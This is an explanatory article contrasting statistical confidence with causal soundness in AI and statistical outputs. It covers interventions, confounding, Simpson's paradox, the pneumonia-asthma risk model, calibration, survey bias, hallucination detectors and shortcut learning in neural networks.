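# Statistical confidence and causal soundness in AI outputs: spurious correlations, proxy targets and how to check for them

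## Prediction, intervention and the difference between them

AI outputs often express confidence through a probability, an interval around an estimate, a p-value, or simply a fluent sentence without hedges. At best, these indications measure how far off the output is likely to be on more data of the same kind. They don't measure whether it will stay right once somebody acts on it, for example by prescribing a drug or raising a price. An output is statistically confident if it has a high stated probability, a narrow interval or a small p-value. It is causally sound if it is right about what would happen if someone changed the variables it names. An output can have either property without the other. A small, well-run clinical trial may give a sound estimate with a wide interval, while a large database may give a very narrow interval around a number that would mislead a doctor who used it to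 choose a treatment.

Causal inference is the study of when data can answer questions about the effects of actions. It developed in statistics, epidemiology, economics and computer science, mostly before today's AI systems existed. Its central distinction is between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value.

### Seeing and doing

P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome y among cases where the variable X happens to have the value x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone set X to x in every case, regardless of what would otherwise have determined its value. The do-notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019), he illustrates the difference by asking what happens if a seller doubles a price. Sales records show what customers bought when the price was high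 in the past, but something had raised it then, perhaps a shortage that also affected every competitor. Customers may react quite differently to the new increase unless the seller can reproduce those market conditions.

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines an intervention as a change to a model with one equation per variable, each giving the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and some background factors. In a hospital, severity of illness might depend on background factors alone, treatment on severity and the doctor's habits, and death on treatment, severity and luck. The operation do(treatment = yes) replaces the equation for treatment with the constant "yes" and leaves the other equations unchanged. P(death | do(treatment = yes)) is the share of patients who die in this altered model. P(death | treatment = yes) is the share of treated patients who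 die in the original model, where receiving treatment is also a clue to how sick a patient was.

Observational data come only from the unaltered model. Different sets of equations can generate the same observational data but imply different effects for an intervention, so, as Pearl argues, every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. A larger sample reduces the uncertainty about a probability but not the dependence on that assumption. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that observational data virtually always leave the effects of interventions underdetermined. Likewise, data on interventions virtually always leave open the answers to what Pearl calls counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in a particular past case if things had gone differently.

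### Where associations come from

Two variables can move together because one causes the other, and anyone who acts on an association is counting on this. But the association can be just as strong when neither variable causes the other.

A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Dechter (2021), in *Identification of Causal Effect*, gives the standard classroom example, in which hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and crime. Selling more ice cream would not increase crime. The correlation between the two is spurious, meaning that it does not come from one causing the other, and it can vanish in another setting. Comparing days with the same temperature would remove it.

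A mediator lies on the path from cause to outcome. For example, a drug may prevent strokes by lowering blood pressure, in which case the association between the drug and strokes is causal. An analyst who compares only patients with equal blood pressure hides the effect they were looking for. Estimating a total effect requires adjusting for confounders but not for mediators, yet both correlate with the supposed cause and with the outcome. This is one reason Pearl rejects any definition of confounding based on correlations alone.

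A collider is a variable that two others both influence. It can create a spurious correlation between them only when someone holds it fixed. If someone tosses two fair coins many times and keeps only the tosses with at least one tail, heads on the first coin guarantees tails on the second, whereas tails on the first leaves the second at fifty-fifty. The filtering has made two independent coins dependent. Selection often works the same way, except that the filtering happens before the analyst gets the data. For example, if either of two unrelated diseases can bring a person to hospital, the diseases will tend to look negatively related among inpatients.

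Correlations can also arise by chance. If you test a hundred unrelated variables against an outcome at the 5% level, about five will be statistically significant. Chance is the only item in this list that p-values and ordinary confidence intervals address, and the only one that a bigger sample fixes.

### A treatment that looks harmful

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 patients with the same illness, half with severe cases and half with mild ones. Its doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

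| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 4,000 | 1,200 (30%) | 1,000 | 400 (40%) |
| Mild | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 4,000 | 400 (10%) |
| All, raw | 5,000 | 1,250 (25%) | 5,000 | 800 (16%) |
| All, adjusted for severity | | 17.5% | | 25% |

In the raw comparison, the death rate is 9 percentage points higher among treated patients than untreated ones. Sampling error cannot explain this gap, because with 5,000 treated and 5,000 untreated patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7.4 to 10.6 points. A model that gave every treated patient a 25% risk of death would be perfectly calibrated for them, since 25% of them die. Yet the treatment lowers the death rate by 10 points among severe cases and by 5 points among mild ones. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

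This happens because the treated patients were sicker to begin with. Four fifths of them were severe cases, which have a 40% death rate without treatment, and one fifth were mild cases, which have a 10% death rate. Without treatment, 34% of them would have died, compared with 16% of the patients whom doctors left untreated. Treatment reduced that 18-point difference by 9 points.

The repair is to give both sides the same mix of patients. With z standing for severity, the raw rate is

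P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

and the rate under intervention, by what Pearl calls the adjustment formula, is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The two formulas differ only in their weights. The raw death rate for treated patients gives severe cases a weight of 80%, their share among treated patients, so it is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. The adjusted rate gives them a weight of 50%, their share among all patients, which gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. The same change raises the untreated rate from 16% to 25%, so treatment lowers the death rate by 7.5 percentage points. Identification is the argument that the adjusted formula gives the causal effect under stated assumptions, and estimation is filling in the rates, with their margin of error, from the hospital's records.

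The assumptions here are that nothing besides severity influences both treatment and death, and that treatment does not change the recorded severity. Each severity group must also contain both treated and untreated patients, or there is no rate to put into the formula. To see why the second assumption matters, suppose the patients had all been alike at the start, and the hospital had recorded severity a week after treatment began. Severity would then be a mediator, because the drug itself would have pushed patients into the severe group. The raw comparison would be correct, and treatment would cause 9 extra deaths per hundred patients. Someone has to know when the hospital recorded severity, because the table would be identical in either case and no analysis of it could reveal the timing.

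Randomisation removes confounding without any such knowledge about the patients. If a coin toss decides who receives treatment, each group gets about 2,500 severe and 2,500 mild patients, and the raw death rates are about 17.5% and 25%, matching the adjusted figures. The toss carries out the intervention written as do(x), replacing the doctors' rule with a mechanism that no feature of the patient can influence. On average, it balances unmeasured features as well as those on the chart. Any single trial will still have some chance differences between the groups, which a confidence interval does cover. Selection bias can return if patients drop out after the toss.

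### The pneumonia model and asthma

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe a mid-1990s project in which several institutions tested machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable if-then rules, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than patients in general.

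The project's doctors thought the pattern was real. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care, where the care was good enough to bring their death rate below average. Caruana's conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that asthmatics probably notice breathing trouble earlier and seek help sooner. The abstract presents this whole explanation as probable; it is the clinicians' informed interpretation, and nobody tested it by experiment. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, remarks that collecting the correct data for asthma would not be ethical.

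The prediction of low risk was correct for asthmatic patients who received the usual care. Held-out test records would have confirmed it, because doctors had treated those patients the same way. But the purpose of the project was to decide whom to send home, which required the risk of death if asthmatic patients were treated at home, P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)). The model instead estimated P(death | asthma), their risk under existing practice, in which they were usually not treated at home. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have withdrawn the care that kept their risk low.

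Intensive care is a mediator here, so asthma may really have lowered deaths in those hospitals by prompting that care. Calling the link a "mere correlation" is therefore slightly inaccurate. But the claim that asthma lowers the risk of death would still be a bad guide for a decision that withholds intensive care.

The neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. (AUC is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random one who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) The team still chose logistic regression. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they worried about errors they had no way to find. For example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive care and also be rated low-risk.

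Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients, 10.86% of whom had died. Their model adds up one visible curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with the latter two conditions also received earlier and more aggressive care. The model had the highest AUC of those compared, 0.857, so its test performance did not reveal that the asthma term could have led to deaths. An expert can delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The corrected value then comes from medical knowledge, because the records contain little data for estimating it.

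### When a correlation is enough

Plenty of useful decisions need only a forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a policymaker who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance with one who wonders whether to carry an umbrella. Both would like to know about rain, but only the first needs to know what causes it. They write the payoff as π(X₀, Y), where X₀ is the decision and Y the outcome, and split the value of changing the decision into two parts:

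dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The first part depends on the level of Y, so it requires a prediction. The second contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the decision on the outcome, so it requires causal inference. An umbrella does not affect the rain, so its second part is zero. A rain dance has no value apart from the rain it might bring, so its first part is zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues use hip and knee replacement among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme, as their real example. The benefits of surgery build up over years, but recovery is painful for months, so a patient who dies soon afterwards endures the pain without getting the benefits. They trained a model on 65,395 operations, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on 32,695 others. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24.2% of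 the tenth with the highest predicted risk. They estimated by simulation that giving this group's operations to eligible patients of median risk would avert about 10,500 futile operations a year across Medicare, but would also postpone surgery for about 38,500 high-risk patients who would have lived.

Even this case depends on causal knowledge from elsewhere. "Prediction Policy Problems" takes the benefits of surgery as known from medicine, and it excludes deaths in the first month because the operation itself may have caused them. It also considers whether the riskiest patients might gain most from a new joint, and finds that signs of need, such as visits for joint pain, do not vary significantly with predicted risk. Death within the year is also only a measurable proxy for an operation not worth having. The case for prediction still holds, but it depends on somebody having checked that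 the second part of the formula is small. In the pneumonia project it was large, because admission changes who dies, so the project was using a predictive model for a causal problem.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) later calculated the return on public money for algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They found that each one had large benefits at no net cost. They call for more development and careful evaluation rather than recommending that governments scale up all of them.

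A forecast based on past practice is not enough when the decision changes the outcome. Explanation also requires more than correlation. A model can predict well while dividing weight among related variables almost arbitrarily, and Kleinberg and colleagues warn that methods tuned for prediction give few useful guarantees about individual coefficients. In the pneumonia model, the curve for age has a small jump at 67, with fairly tight error bars. The jump might be due to retirement, a change of insurance, or an interaction with an unmeasured variable. The tight error bars make noise a less likely explanation, but they can't be used to distinguish between the others.

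Moving to a new setting can break a forecast even if nobody wants to intervene. In the invented hospital, the raw association is 9 points more deaths with the drug. In a hospital where doctors happened to treat at random, it would be 7.5 points fewer, with the same drug and the same kinds of patient. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated a related failure. They trained models to predict lung cancer from smoking and diet, with or without lung volume, which is a collider in their set-up. The models with lung volume predicted better on fresh data of the same kind, but worse on data from a simulated randomised trial, where lung volume no longer varied with the treatment. Pichler and Hartig knew which variable to drop because they had built the causal structure themselves. Anyone choosing a model from the original data alone would have had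 good reason to keep it.

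## What a confidence score or interval certifies

Every confidence figure, such as a classifier's probability or the interval around an estimate, comes from a particular calculation and depends on conditions that the figure does not show.

### How models calculate confidence

A classifier computes a score z_k for each label k and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, usually with the softmax function:

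p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Training adjusts the scores so that the correct labels in the training data get high probabilities. The output therefore estimates P(label | input) among cases that arise in the same way as the training data.

Some systems also report a confidence figure, which can be less informative than it looks. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited five models that return probabilities over a fixed list of options without writing any text. In the four smaller models, the confidence figure was always 1 − H(p)/ln K, where K is the number of options and H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. In one example, a patient with chest pressure and very low blood pressure gets 89.6% for "immediate" care, 6.1% for "urgent" and 4.3% for "non-urgent", with a confidence of 0.632.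 A user could easily read this as a 63% chance that the answer is right, but it only measures how concentrated the three probabilities are.

The probabilities also depend on what else is in the request. When Delaunay put two questions to the smallest model together instead of separately, between 11.7% and 22.4% of its yes-or-no answers flipped. In a larger model from the same series, only 0.1% to 0.2% did.

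A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the prompt and the text so far. A common summary of an N-token answer is perplexity, exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(x_i | x_<i)), which is low when the model gave those tokens high probabilities. Perplexity measures how expected the wording is, so a false answer may have a high probability because the training text contained many similar sentences. A correct answer may also have a low probability because the probability is split among the many ways to phrase it.

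A model generates a stated confidence such as "90% sure" in the same way as any other text, and nothing forces the number to match the model's token probabilities or past accuracy.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree. Repetition averages out the randomness in the model's word choice. But all the answers come from the same model, so an association that causes an error in one answer will usually cause it in the others.

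### Calibration and shortcuts

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies: of the cases given 80%, 80% turn out true. In symbols, a classifier f is calibrated if E[Y | f(X) = α] = α for every probability α that it gives, where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Researchers usually measure departures from this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort n predictions into bins by confidence and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin B_m:

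ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

For example, suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 600 cases and gets 480 right, and assigns 60% confidence to 400 cases and gets 240 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and zero, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

This definition concerns only outputs and outcomes, so a model can satisfy it while using a shortcut. Suppose a model must distinguish two kinds of animal in photographs, and the background matches the animal in 90% of them. A model that uses only the background and reports 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated on these photographs. If the match falls to 50% in a new set, the model still reports 90% but is right only half the time, and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.40. Testing it on more photographs from the original source would not have revealed the problem.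 Recalibrating it on labelled photographs from the new source would lower its confidence to an accurate 50%, but the model would still ignore the animal.

In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) looked for this combination in five older language models, including BERT, after training them on eight text-classification tasks. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if the words that contributed most to it were among those most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. In every task, more than half of all predictions met this test. When judging whether sentences were grammatical, BERT had the lowest ECE (0.11) and the highest share of shortcut predictions (67%). Two other models had an ECE of 0.22 and a share of about 54%.

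Bihani and Rayz conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but there are exceptions. When the models sorted questions by type, BERT again had the highest share of shortcut predictions (97%) but by far the worst calibration (an ECE of 0.39). Their test also counts the word "awesome" as a shortcut to a positive label, although a model that judges sentiment arguably should use it. The results are better evidence that a well-calibrated model can rely on shortcuts than that better-calibrated models generally rely on them more.

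Calibration can also depend on how a model reports its confidence. Delaunay also used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words to judge whether one sentence implies another. A general-purpose language model had a calibration error of 0.144 on HANS when Delaunay read its confidence from token probabilities, and 0.378 when the model wrote its confidence in a structured answer. The models that return only probabilities did better, with errors of 0.030 to 0.087 for those with at least 4 billion parameters. However, they are different models, so the output format may not explain all of that advantage.

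### Why stated confidence tends to be too high

Part of the inflation in stated confidence seems to come from a small set of components inside the model. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two language models with about 3 billion parameters answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99 in a separate step. They took wrong answers that had received high ratings, replaced each with the correct answer, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. In many cases the model was then less likely to give a high rating, even though the answer was now correct. They used these cases to trace which components pushed the rating up.

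The components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same across different sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the models' tendency towards high numbers. Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the ten most important components while the model gave its rating. With the best setting they tried for each model, the ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in one and from 0.570 to 0.018 in the other. A similar adjustment worked in a 7-billion-parameter model, the largest they tested.

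The adjustment changes only the ratings, so it doesn't make the answers more accurate. It can also make the ratings less informative. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (lower is better), improves when a model is calibrated and also when it rates right answers higher than wrong ones. In the second model, the setting with the lowest ECE had a Brier score of 0.161, while another setting had a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). This suggests that the best-calibrated ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

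### Standard errors, p-values and intervals

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one random sample to the next. For the average of n independent observations it is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual values. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the average of all their estimates. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the one observed, if the true value were zero and the rest of the statistical model were correct.

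All of these calculations assume that the observations are a random sample from the population of interest, and that the analyst did not choose the analysis after seeing the results. They do not take confounding into account. The gap they leave out is the first term in the standard breakdown of an estimate's error. If θ is the true value and θ̂ the estimate, then

E[(θ̂ − θ)²] = (E[θ̂] − θ)² + Var(θ̂).

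The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. The bias is the distance between the true value and the value on which the estimate is centred, and the variance is the square of the standard error. As the sample size n grows, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the bias does not change.

In the hypothetical hospital, treatment lowers the death rate by 7.5 percentage points, but the raw comparison gives an increase of 9 points on average, so its bias is 16.5 points.

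| Patients | 95% interval for the raw difference | Variance (squared points) | Bias² (squared points) | Square root of mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.4 to 10.6 points | 0.64 | 272 | 16.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 8.8 to 9.2 points | 0.0064 | 272 | 16.5 points |

With a hundred times as many patients, the interval is a tenth as wide, but the typical error barely changes. Both intervals have the wrong sign for the treatment's effect. A randomised trial with only about 24 patients would have the same mean squared error as the raw comparison with a million, but its 95% interval would extend about 32 points either side of the estimate, so its imprecision would be clear.

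### The big data paradox

Bias can also come from who ends up in the data. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the resulting error in an average:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here n is the number of people in the sample, N is the size of the population, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's value of that quantity and whether they are in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ at around 1/√N, which is tiny for a large population. When people decide for themselves whether to respond, ρ can be larger. The error then depends on the share of the population in the sample, and even millions of people can be a small share.

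Meng used a large election survey to estimate ρ for reported support for Donald Trump in 2016, and got about −0.005. He then applied this value to a survey of 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. If true support were 50%, σ would be 0.5 and the middle term would be √99, so the survey would be off by about 2.5 percentage points, but the usual formula would give a margin of error of about 0.06 points. A simple random sample of about 400 people would have the same mean squared error. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for the way more data makes people surer of a wrong estimate.

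Researchers can rarely calculate ρ, because this requires knowing the true population average. American surveys about COVID-19 vaccination were an exception, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these counts with three surveys of adults. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave overestimated it by 14 points. Both surveys' intervals were very narrow, and those of the Facebook survey were too small to see on a chart.

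A much smaller survey by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses per wave, was off by 4.2 points at that time. Its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people.

Reporting delays cause errors in the CDC's figures, but even a 10% error in the count would amount to only about 6 percentage points. Some of the Facebook survey's error arose because it did not weight responses by education and underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. But the Census survey did weight by education and race and was still far off. Bradley and colleagues note that the Facebook survey's designers intended it mainly for comparisons between places and over time. But its errors grew from month to month, so it exaggerated the trend, and in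 March its ranking of the states by vaccination rate had little in common with the CDC's, though the agreement improved by May.

Surveys in other countries had similar errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37% for an Indian survey with a median of 25,000 responses and 14% for one with 2,700. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* reports that 29 of 34 estimates of the vaccination rate in Germany differed significantly from the benchmark. If random sampling had been the only source of error, we would expect about two to differ significantly.

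### Confident errors in language models

Developers use confidence measures to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. They hope the model will be less confident when it makes something up. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this still works when a spurious correlation suggests the false answer.

Wang and colleagues generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with six attributes, such as birth city, university and employer. A person's surname determined the associated attribute with probability ρ, the strength of the correlation in this experiment. Otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers trained small language models on 10,000 of the profiles, each written in 50 different ways, and then on questions and answers about half of those people. They kept the other 10,000 profiles for testing.

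When ρ is 0, a model that was not trained on a person's profile has nothing to base an answer on, and the confidence measures often reflect this. But when ρ is 0.9, the model can confidently give the answer the surname points to, even without any other information about the person. Wang and colleagues tried detectors based on perplexity, entropy, attention patterns and the model's internal activations. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and most were unreliable at 0.9. The same happened when the researchers trained an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model on the profiles.

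They also trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people. At higher values of ρ, the models refused fewer of these questions and recalled fewer facts about people they had learned about. Models with 100 million and 1 billion parameters showed the same decline, so size did not help within that range, though this may not hold for much larger models.

Wang and colleagues also tested larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Nobody knows the strength of the spurious correlations in these models' training data, so the researchers estimated it from how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names appeared together more often, GPT-5 and three open models, including DeepSeek-V3, gave higher confidence ratings and repeated the same answer more consistently across ten attempts.

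Higher confidence can be reasonable, because names that often appear together may well belong together. The stronger evidence comes from two of the open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. As names appeared together more often, the detectors became steadily worse at telling these models' correct answers from their false ones, and for the most frequent pairings they were barely better than chance. But the researchers did not control the correlation here as they did with the surnames, so the questions may also differ in other ways.

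Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation using a simpler kind of model. Each example in their theorem is a point on a high-dimensional sphere with a label of +1 or −1. In some regions, a point's position predicts its label with 99% accuracy, much as a surname might predict a birthplace. In the rest, both labels are equally likely, so the model can only learn the label by memorising the example. The model's confidence is the size of its output, and a detector flags any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold.

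The theorem covers models that fit every training example exactly but still predict well on new ones. As the training data grow, such a model's confidence on new points in the predictable regions approaches 0.98 or more, so any threshold below 0.98 will let through answers about examples the model has never seen. This confidence comes from generalisation. Wang and colleagues show that a model can avoid it by only memorising, but then it learns nothing it can apply to new cases. Their proof concerns kernel regression, which predicts from similarity to the training examples. Kernel regression approximates very wide neural networks under certain conditions, so the proof suggests a mechanism for language models but does not establish that they behave this way.

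### Calibration in several settings at once

A calibration check is much more informative when the model has to pass it separately in each of several settings. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) give the example of a model that assigns some patients a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the model may be calibrated on the combined records, but something it relies on is related to illness differently in each hospital.

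The animal photographs show how this can rule out a shortcut. Suppose the background matches the animal in 90% of photographs from one source and 70% from another. The animal's shape, as detected by the model, indicates the right label 75% of the time in both sources. The two animals are equally common, and errors in the two clues are independent. The table gives the probability that each clue is right.

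| Clue | First source | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| Background alone | 90% | 70% |
| Shape alone | 75% | 75% |
| Shape and background, when they agree | 96% | 88% |
| Shape, when the background disagrees | 25% | 56% |

If the sources contribute equally, the background predicts the correct label in 80% of all photographs. A model that uses only the background and assigns 80% confidence is calibrated on the combined data, and it is more accurate than one that uses only the shape. But it is underconfident on the first source and overconfident on the second, and no single probability would be right for both. A model that also considers whether the shape and background agree has the same problem, because the correct probabilities in both of those rows depend on the source.

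A model that reads only the shape and gives 75% is calibrated on both sources, and would stay calibrated on a third where the background matched half the time. Wald and colleagues analyse a problem of this form and find one other solution, which is to give every photograph the same probability. Here that would be 50%, which is calibrated but useless, so a model must be required to be accurate as well as calibrated.

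Wald and colleagues also prove a more general theorem for a linear classifier whose features follow normal distributions within each class. If the classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many settings as there are spurious features, it gives no weight to any spurious feature. The settings must also differ sufficiently from one another, a condition that fails only for exceptional combinations of means and covariances. The proof assumes exact calibration and unlimited data, as well as a causal structure with no hidden variables and no direct effect of the setting on the label. They present the theorem as motivation for their method, not as a full justification for using it in practice.

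The method adds a penalty for miscalibration in each training setting. On images of tissue that might contain tumours, it raised accuracy from 66.7% to 75.8% at a hospital that was not in the training data. In an experiment with coloured digits, Wald and colleagues trained 300 models on data where colour was a shortcut, then reversed the link between colour and digit. Models with a lower average ECE across the training settings were much more accurate after the reversal, and the correlation between ECE and accuracy was −0.92. Settings can also be defined by people's sensitive attributes, as in *FAIRM* (2024), where a similar requirement serves as a test of fairness between groups.

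Comparing settings cannot expose a shortcut that works equally well in all of them. If the background had matched the animal in 90% of photographs from both sources, the background-only model would still have passed the comparison. A feature can also be stable without being a cause. Wald and colleagues mention infections that show up on chest X-rays as a symptom of lung cancer. If lung cancer leads to these infections equally often in every hospital, a model can use them and be calibrated everywhere, but treating the infections would not cure the cancer.

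## How models learn shortcuts

We should expect ordinary training, not just careless training, to produce something close to the background-only model in the animal photographs. Training looks for a rule with a low average error on the available examples, and a feature that goes with the label can lower that error equally well whether the link comes from what the label means or from how somebody collected the data.

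### Average error and predictive features

Most classifiers learn by minimising the average log loss. The log loss for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. For each set of features, the table gives the lowest average loss a model can reach on the first source of animal photographs, where the background is right 90% of the time and the shape 75%. It also gives the same model's loss in a place where the background matches only half the time.

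| Features the model uses | Loss in the training source | Loss where the background matches half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None (always 50%) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Shape | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Background | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| Shape and background | 0.28 | 0.99 |

Training therefore favours the model in the bottom row. A model that already uses the shape as well as possible can still halve its loss by also using the background. That model then does worse in the new place than one that assigns every photograph a probability of 50%.

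In general, if a model already uses the intended features C, adding a feature S lowers the best achievable log loss by

H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, S),

where H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty about the label Y that remains once C is known. The difference is zero only if S carries no further information about the label. Causes do not appear anywhere in the formula, so a feature that predicts the label through a confounder or a quirk of data collection counts as much as any other.

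In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) builds a theorem on this. He argues that a model trained in one setting will use that setting's spurious features and do worse in some other setting, while a model that uses only causal features has the best worst-case performance. The first step agrees with the calculation above, as long as the spurious feature adds information. But the proof treats any feature with a stable relation to the label as a cause. Infections are a counterexample when lung cancer is the label, because the cancer causes them.

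### Why the easiest feature wins

A model may neglect an intended feature that predicts as well as a shortcut, even though the loss only explains why it would use both. This depends on the order in which the model learns features during training. Neural networks tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones, which is known as simplicity bias. In photographs, detecting a colour or texture takes much less computation than detecting the outline of an animal that might be facing in any direction.

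*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from image recognition. Standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. They can fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one network described a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. In extreme cases, a network's decision depends on a single pixel that happens to predict the label.

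A model with only two weights shows how an easy feature can crowd out a harder one. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let both features be right in every training example. The shortcut has the value s = 3y and the intended feature has the value c = y, with the factor of 3 standing for the shortcut being easier to extract. The model's score is z = w_s·s + w_c·c, and the probability it gives to the correct label is p = 1/(1 + exp(−yz)). At each training step, a weight changes in proportion to

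(1 − p) · y · (value of the feature).

So w_s grows by 3(1 − p) while w_c grows by 1 − p. If both start at zero, w_s is always three times w_c. Since s is also three times as large as c, the shortcut contributes nine tenths of the score.

When p reaches 99%, the score is 4.60 in favour of the correct label, with 4.14 from the shortcut and 0.46 from the intended feature. The factor 1 − p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so each step is a fiftieth of its original size and learning has almost stopped. The gradient determines how training adjusts each weight, and little of it is left for the slower feature once the faster one fits the examples, an effect called gradient starvation.

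If the two features disagree in a new case, the shortcut's contribution of 4.14 outweighs the intended feature's 0.46, and the model gives the wrong label a probability of 97.5%. If the shortcut is missing (s = 0), the model gives the right label a probability of only 61%, even though the intended feature correctly predicted the label in every training example.

Real shortcuts usually have exceptions, and those the model gets confidently wrong have a large effect on training. With cross-entropy loss, an example's effect on the weights scales roughly with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. If p is 99% in 990 examples and 1% in ten exceptions, the ten together affect the weights about as much as the 990. They may teach the model to use the intended feature. But a large network can also memorise the ten exceptions, which reduces the training loss just as effectively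 without helping the model handle new ones.

### Rules that an ordinary test cannot separate

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate a shortcut with simple images of stars and moons. In the training images, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. They use this task to arrange decision rules in four levels, each a subset of the one before:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel.
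2. Rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit, meaning that they fail on new images of the same kind.
3. Rules that also work on a test set drawn in the same way as the training data. Shortcuts belong here.
4. The intended rule, which also works on images that differ systematically from the training data.

At least three rules reach the third level: classifying by shape, by position, and by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained used position. It easily classified new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape.

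Developers usually make a test set by splitting their data at random, so the test images contain the same coincidences as the training images. For any two rules f and g,

|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f(X) ≠ g(X)),

where the probability is the share of test inputs on which the rules give different answers. If position and shape always agree, that share is zero, and a test set of a billion images could not separate the two rules. If they disagree in 1% of images, the scores can differ by at most one percentage point. A held-out test set does catch overfitting, which may be why a good test score seems to prove more than it does.

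The star and moon images do not determine which rule is intended either. People expect a classifier of stars and moons to use shape, but somebody sorting images by layout might want it to use position. When the data fit more than one rule, the model's design has to determine which one it learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the position rule, because it applies the same pattern detectors at every position in an image.

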